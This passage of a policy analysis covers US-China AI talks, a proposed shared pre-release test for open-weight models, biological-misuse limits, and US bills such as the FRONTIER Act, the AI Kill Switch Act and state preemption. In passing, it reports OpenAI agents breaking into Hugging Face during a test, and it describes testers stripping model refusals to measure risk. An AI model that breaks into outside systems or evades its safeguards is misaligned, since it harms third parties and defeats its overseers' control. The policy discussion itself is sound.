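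Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. But jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Qing Yuan also blames unnamed countries' export controls for destroying the trust needed to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. As a remedy, the essay proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

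The essay is evidence that Chinese leaders don't dismiss the danger, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept a limit on Chinese models to reduce it.

### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

In September 2026 Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the texts they published, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls it AI. The White House promised the next exchange by November. The Korea Times took this to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

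After that meeting, on November 19, Trump said the two leaders had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

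| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | The same | Yes, in matching texts |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed in September | The same | Yes, but without a start date or details |
| Human role in military decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | A general call for human control of AI | No |
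| "Joint guardrails" | Agreed in November, according to Trump | No matching announcement | No |
| Limits on open-weight models | None announced | None announced | No |

The military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent's descriptions of it also differ. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers first to "any military decisions" and later to launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

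The incident channel could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings and limit damage. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead. Chinese officials might have taken it for an attack by the American government, which could have used the channel to quickly tell them what had happened and which machines to disconnect. But according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026), the two governments have not said which incidents would justify a message or what they would share.

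The leaders also want different things from the talks. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, while Xi, at the White House, stressed human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Beijing had dismissed Amodei's pacing plan as a bid for hegemony. The two governments therefore seem unlikely to agree soon to slow development, but they could still agree on something narrower.

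### What would a shared test for open releases need?

Amodei has proposed narrower agreements, including tests for acute risks and a global standards body. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thinks any agreement must either come with strong verification or be narrow enough that a country gains no decisive military advantage by cheating.

A rule requiring tests before anyone publishes the weights of a capable model would meet the second condition unusually well. If a Chinese company broke the rule and published a dangerous model, American companies and agencies could download it the same day, so China would share the danger and gain no exclusive weapon. By contrast, a country that broke a limit on training in secret could keep the resulting model to itself.

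The two countries would first have to agree on which models to test. They could start with the compute threshold that California and the Chinese draft share, but at present it would miss every published Chinese model. They could use size instead, which is easy to measure in an open-weight model, but developers can design around a limit of two trillion weights. A short screening test for dangerous abilities would be a better way to choose, since a small model can be dangerous too.

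The full test would have to measure what the model can do after someone has tampered with it. Testers could get a fixed amount of time and computing power to remove the model's refusals and train it on dangerous material, then check whether it gives a novice real help. The pass mark would have to be a fixed level of danger, so that successive American and Chinese releases couldn't keep raising it.

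Neither country's developers would hand unpublished weights to the other's government, so each government would have to test its own companies' models. The other side could check the results afterwards:

1. The testers record a cryptographic hash of the file they tested, so that anyone can tell whether the developer published the same one.
2. After publication, the other country downloads the model and runs its own secret questions.
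3. If the results differ a lot, the two testing institutes compare methods through the official dialogue.

This check works only on models that developers publish. A model that fails the test stays private, and the other country has to trust that nobody is using it for weapons. A developer might also avoid the test by leaking weights anonymously, which would be hard to prevent, though the Rakuten case shows that a model's files can reveal where it came from. By the time anyone discovered a violation, copies would be widespread, so the rule would depend on each government punishing its own companies.

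China could easily add such a test to its registration process, since developers must already register certain releases in advance and may soon need licences for them. The United States has no equivalent, because its federal review is voluntary and leaves out open-weight models. If American negotiators asked China to test models before release, they would be asking for something the US government doesn't require of Meta or Amazon.

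### Why start with biology?

The case for starting with biological misuse is that neither government has much to gain from it. A virus that escapes or that a terrorist releases can kill people in both countries, and an army can't aim it reliably. A joint limit on cyber abilities, by contrast, would take away something each side wants, because both governments spy on foreign computers and defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

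Developers would also lose less business from a biological limit, because few of their customers need a model that can explain how to modify a pathogen. Both countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing such weapons (but has no inspectors), so their diplomats would not have to negotiate the principle of a ban again.

There are some signs of Chinese interest. The October draft would ban the export of certain techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or making them more dangerous, with none of the exceptions that apply to other biotechnology, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Cheung and Wang report that the Chinese scholar Huang Li has proposed barring developers from publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist,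 said in November that models would soon be good enough at biology to do harm.

However, the draft's ban covers laboratory techniques, and none of the AI entries that Colville lists mentions biological ability, so a Chinese developer could still get an automatic licence for a model that helps with pathogens. Biological ability is also harder to test than hacking ability. A hacking test can check automatically whether an exploit works, but nobody should make a virus to find out whether a model's instructions were right. Testers need experts to judge the answers, and the questions can be too dangerous to share with another government. The two countries could begin by comparing how they run such tests and what counts as failure, without exchanging the questions.

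Qing Yuan lists disease monitoring among the less sensitive subjects. Talks about detecting outbreaks early would give scientists from both countries a reason to meet, and could lead to discussion of what an AI model should not be able to help with.

### Does American restraint encourage Chinese restraint?

Supporters of American rules often hope that China will follow the example, while opponents expect it to exploit any pause. In the earlier illustration, an American rule lowered the chance of a disaster in either country from 19% to about 12%. If China adopts the same rule, the chance falls to about 4%. But if Chinese laboratories respond by rushing ahead and double their own risk from 10% to 20%, the chance rises to about 22%, which is higher than the 19% with no American rule.

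Some evidence supports the hopeful view. The Commerce Ministry said it had consulted international practice when drafting its controls, and the compute threshold in those controls first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, four months after Anthropic began doing something similar with Mythos Preview. Chinese regulators and developers clearly pay attention to American methods, which they can copy only if Americans develop them.

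It is harder to show that American restraint caused any of this. Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset and wants to keep it from others. The Commerce Ministry also gave a self-interested reason, that attackers could use such tools against China's own infrastructure. Both motives would exist even if American companies had no safeguards. Alibaba may have withheld Qwen's weights mainly to sell more access to the model.

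Evidence that Chinese companies exploit American restraint is mixed too. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, and Chinese companies would surely try to win customers during a longer American pause. But Z.ai was taking advantage of a sudden loss of supply. There is no example of a Chinese laboratory taking more risks because an American one had published a safety framework or tested whether a model could help with pathogens, and it is hard to see what it would gain by doing so.

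Whether the United States can act before China therefore depends on what it holds back. If American companies slow their research, a Chinese competitor can catch up, and the incentive to exploit the pause grows with its length. If they keep dangerous biological knowledge out of published models, they give up almost nothing that a competitor could use to overtake them. The United States can therefore restrict that knowledge without waiting for China, but it has good reason to make a long research slowdown conditional on China doing the same.

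Chip controls make an agreement harder. Bessent calls America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, while Qing Yuan presents export controls as a reason the two countries can't trust each other. Yet the November rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they still discussed AI. Beijing may be willing to talk about shared dangers while the dispute over chips continues, particularly if the subject is pathogens rather than the pace of development.

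## How has the argument shaped American AI bills and politics?

An American negotiator who asks Beijing to test its open models would need a similar rule at home, but Congress had passed no frontier safety law by early December 2026. The "but, China" argument is one reason, though its influence is easy to overstate because politicians bring up China in many debates where it isn't the deciding issue. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a June Senate hearing at which Tim Scott, the banking committee chair, said the country could not afford to let China gain a technological edge. Senator Jim Banks said no contest mattered more. Both parties agreed on keeping the lead, so the remarks didn't help anyone choose between safety rules.

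### The state bills

SB 1047 is the strongest example of a bill that the China argument may have killed. The open letter that warned of China taking the lead also called the bill "catastrophic" for innovation. OpenAI argued instead that Congress should write such laws, according to the Taipei Times. Governor Newsom asked for rules with a firmer empirical basis, which is not an argument about China either. He may have worried about China without saying so, but he signed SB 53 a year later, after DeepSeek's R1 had made Chinese competition much more vivid.

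The China argument may have done more to weaken SB 53 than to stop SB 1047. SB 1047 would have held companies liable for severe harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report safety information. But companies would have fought liability even if China had no AI industry, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the argument.

New York and Illinois then passed frontier laws of their own. A similar bill in Utah, HB 286, would have made large developers publish safety plans, report incidents and, for some chatbots, write child-protection plans. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Senate did not pass the bill. The letter probably changed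 the outcome, but the administration objects to state AI laws generally, and the quoted parts of the letter don't mention China. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator of his own party by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

### The campaign to override state laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The technology industry and the Trump administration want it for AI, and have tried several ways to get it since 2025.

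| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws in the budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Preemption in the annual defense bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money | No state law struck down so far |
| March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
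| June 2026 | A draft House bill freezing state laws on AI development for three years | The sponsors split it into separate bills |
| July 2026 | A narrower override in the FRONTIER Act | One of the two lead sponsors is rewriting it |

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives much of this history, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) mentions the failed defense-bill attempt.

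The lost-lead claim somewhat supports preemption, because complying with fifty sets of rules costs more than complying with one. The futility claim doesn't support it, because if Chinese weights make California's rules useless, they also make the same rules useless at the federal level.

The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if it is right, it mostly concerns how quickly businesses use AI. Overriding SB 53 and the RAISE Act would do little for a hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot, because those laws impose no duties on hospitals.

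The closest thing to a success came in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI law in May with a weaker one based on notices. It did so while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the old law, and before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC maintains that the president has no power to cancel state laws.

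Opposition to preemption comes from both parties. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze. Fiefia, one of the signers, said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states.

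### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page agreement at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the four things each company promised:

- controls that monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and after release;
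- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord has no penalties, and it doesn't say who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Musk described it as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading only its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

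Competition with China was part of Trump's case for keeping the AI accord voluntary. Earlier that day he had said of AI, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot" (Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two weeks earlier he had called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and written that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. Someone who believes both of those things would reject binding rules even if China had no AI. The China argument helped justify the voluntary approach, but Trump might well have chosen it anyway.

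The accord's text allows for legislation, saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A law that only codified them would be hard to oppose for helping China. The companies have already agreed to pay for the audits, so making them compulsory would add little cost unless the law set a much higher standard.

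### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on larger developers.

| Developer | Size, over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
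| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Also hire a licensed outside body that judges, at least every six months, whether the company's precautions are adequate |

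The last duty goes well beyond SB 53, which lets a company set its own standard. Under the bill, the outside body would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill also treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report July's attack on Hugging Face within three days of realising what had happened.

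The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". An initial suspension order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

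The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In most cases the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. Anthropic had neither of these protections when Commerce acted against Fable 5 in June. The government could still try to avoid the procedure by arguing that a future export order was based on a lesser danger.

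The bill has no separate rules for open-weight models, but its general rules affect them. It lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new risk report. An emergency order would apply to modified copies of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. That might include a cloud company that hosts the model under an agreement with the developer, but probably not someone with no ties to the developer who downloaded the weights.

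The bill covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so a Chinese company that sells access to Americans could fall under it. But every Chinese model released by late October fell below the compute threshold, so even an emergency order couldn't cover GLM-5.3, despite its skill at writing exploits.

Officials running the system could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train capable models with less compute, the law would cover a shrinking share of dangerous models. Supporters of the futility claim are right that this is a flaw, although Congress could fix it by adding a test of what models can do.

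Another phrase in the bill could write the futility claim into law. The bill counts a model's help with weapons as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available". Like SB 53, it has a separate exemption for information that is publicly available from another source, but that source can't be an AI model. The phrase "is not publicly available" has no such limit, so an American developer could argue that its model's help doesn't count because Kimi K3 gives the same help. Regulators would answer that this reading makes the limit on the exemption pointless, and they would have a good case. If the developer won, though, each capable Chinese release would reduce what American companies have to assess.

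**State law.** As introduced, the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The clause is much narrower than the freeze proposed in June but, unlike the freeze, has no expiry date. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. Their attorneys general could also help enforce the federal rules.

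The sponsors cite competition with China as a reason for the bill. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that innovation and guardrails are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

### The kill switch and the pause

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would make companies keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in compute to train. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system the year before. Defying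 an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

The bill followed the Hugging Face attack but might not have covered it. Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the attack began during a test with a model OpenAI had not released.

A shutdown duty suits closed models, because a developer can't switch off weights that other people have downloaded. The revenue test would probably exempt many open-weight developers, American and Chinese, because models that people run for free earn their developers little. If Congress removed that test, no developer could fully comply after publishing a model's weights, so the duty would effectively ban powerful American open models while Chinese copies stayed available.

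Lieu would accept a federal law that overrides weaker state laws, but not one that stops states from going further.

A third group of bills would stop some development altogether. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill against self-improving models, to last until federal safeguards are in place. The lost-lead claim is much stronger against these bills than against the other two groups. An American pause wouldn't stop Chinese laboratories, and creating and staffing a new agency could easily take longer than the current lead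 of roughly six months.

The argument does seem to have influenced Congress. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee handling the FRONTIER Act, rejected a pause because "China's not going to stop" (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*). Lieu also ruled out slowing down. But both want a kill switch, and Guthrie opposed doing nothing, so they treat China as a reason to choose targeted rules over a halt.

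Senator Mark Warner's planned SAFE AI Act includes federal testing and would also prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. That ban might apply to people in the United States who distribute tools for removing refusals from Chinese models, whom neither House bill covers directly.

### What did the election change?

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Much of that concern was about electricity bills and land, so the poll is weak evidence of what voters think about frontier safety or China.

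The first visible effect is on preemption. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

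Democrats still can't legislate alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. With every member voting, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that, because of these thresholds, only light rules have much chance of becoming law.

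That may be right, but a veto would also leave the state laws in force. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more states, so states are likely to pass more of these laws. If Trump blocks a federal law because it would slow American companies, those companies could end up with more rules to follow. This gives Trump and the industry a reason to bargain. They would most want a single national standard, but many Democrats refuse to give them one that stops states from going further. As of December 4, lawmakers had not agreed on preemption, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

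Limits on chip sales may pass sooner, because the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding them to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. Presidents find defense bills hard to veto, and Congress overrode Trump when he vetoed one at the end of his first term. Lawmakers have responded to fear of China more by drafting detailed chip limits than by cutting text from the safety bills.

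### Are the people who use the argument consistent?

Critics point out that some people who oppose safety rules because of China also want to sell China advanced chips. The charge fits the Trump administration fairly well. After it agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, the Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, was approved to buy 75,000 of them. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

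If all those chips were about as powerful as an H100, they would add roughly a fifth to the compute that the Institute for Progress expects China to have in 2026. By the method used earlier for safety rules, that would shorten the American lead by one to two months, while SB 53 probably shortens it by days. David Sacks, who said that "every month counts", supported chip sales as Trump's AI adviser.

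Huang and Sacks, who support chip sales to China, argue that if Nvidia can't sell there, Huawei will take its customers and use the revenue to make better chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology, while holding back the best products. Sales also help pay for Nvidia's research, and Trump wanted the government to take a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales to China.

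Beijing's efforts to steer its companies away from the H200 suggest that it shares part of this analysis. But the analysis is weaker for the next few years, because Huawei's output is so limited that American chips would mostly add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's.

Whether the two positions fit together depends on what a person means by leading. If it means American companies supplying the world's chips and models, a person can oppose both export controls and safety rules, because both make it harder to sell. But supporting chip sales is hard to reconcile with the claim that a few months' advantage in the best models will decide the century. Sacks has made both kinds of argument.

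Many people who use the argument don't have this problem. Banks, who said no contest mattered more than beating China, sponsored a 2025 bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Johnson says AI legislation can't be rushed, and he supports the new chip limits. People on the other side can face a similar charge if they call China too dangerous to sell chips to but not dangerous enough to worry about when regulating American companies. They can answer it well if their rules would cause delays of only days, but much less well if they want a long pause.

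### Why an interested motive doesn't settle the matter

Almost everyone with influence in this debate has money at stake. That includes supporters of regulation such as Anthropic, which would gain customers if a badly drafted shutdown requirement made free models harder to publish.

After Huang acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, Senator Elizabeth Warren said his actions showed why he "cannot be trusted" and why Congress must pass laws. The affair is a good reason to check Nvidia's claims about where its chips go, but it has no bearing on whether Huawei would gain from an export ban or how much an audit costs OpenAI.

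A speaker's interest in the outcome matters most when they ask others to rely on their word. Amodei says incidents like the Hugging Face attack have also happened at Anthropic, and outsiders can't confirm how serious they were without access to the company's records. But his income is irrelevant to his claim that nobody can recall published weights, because anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 can see that it still runs. Sacks claims that strict rules would make the United States lose its lead. Voters and legislators can also check this without deciding who is sincere, by estimating how many months of that lead a particular bill would take away.
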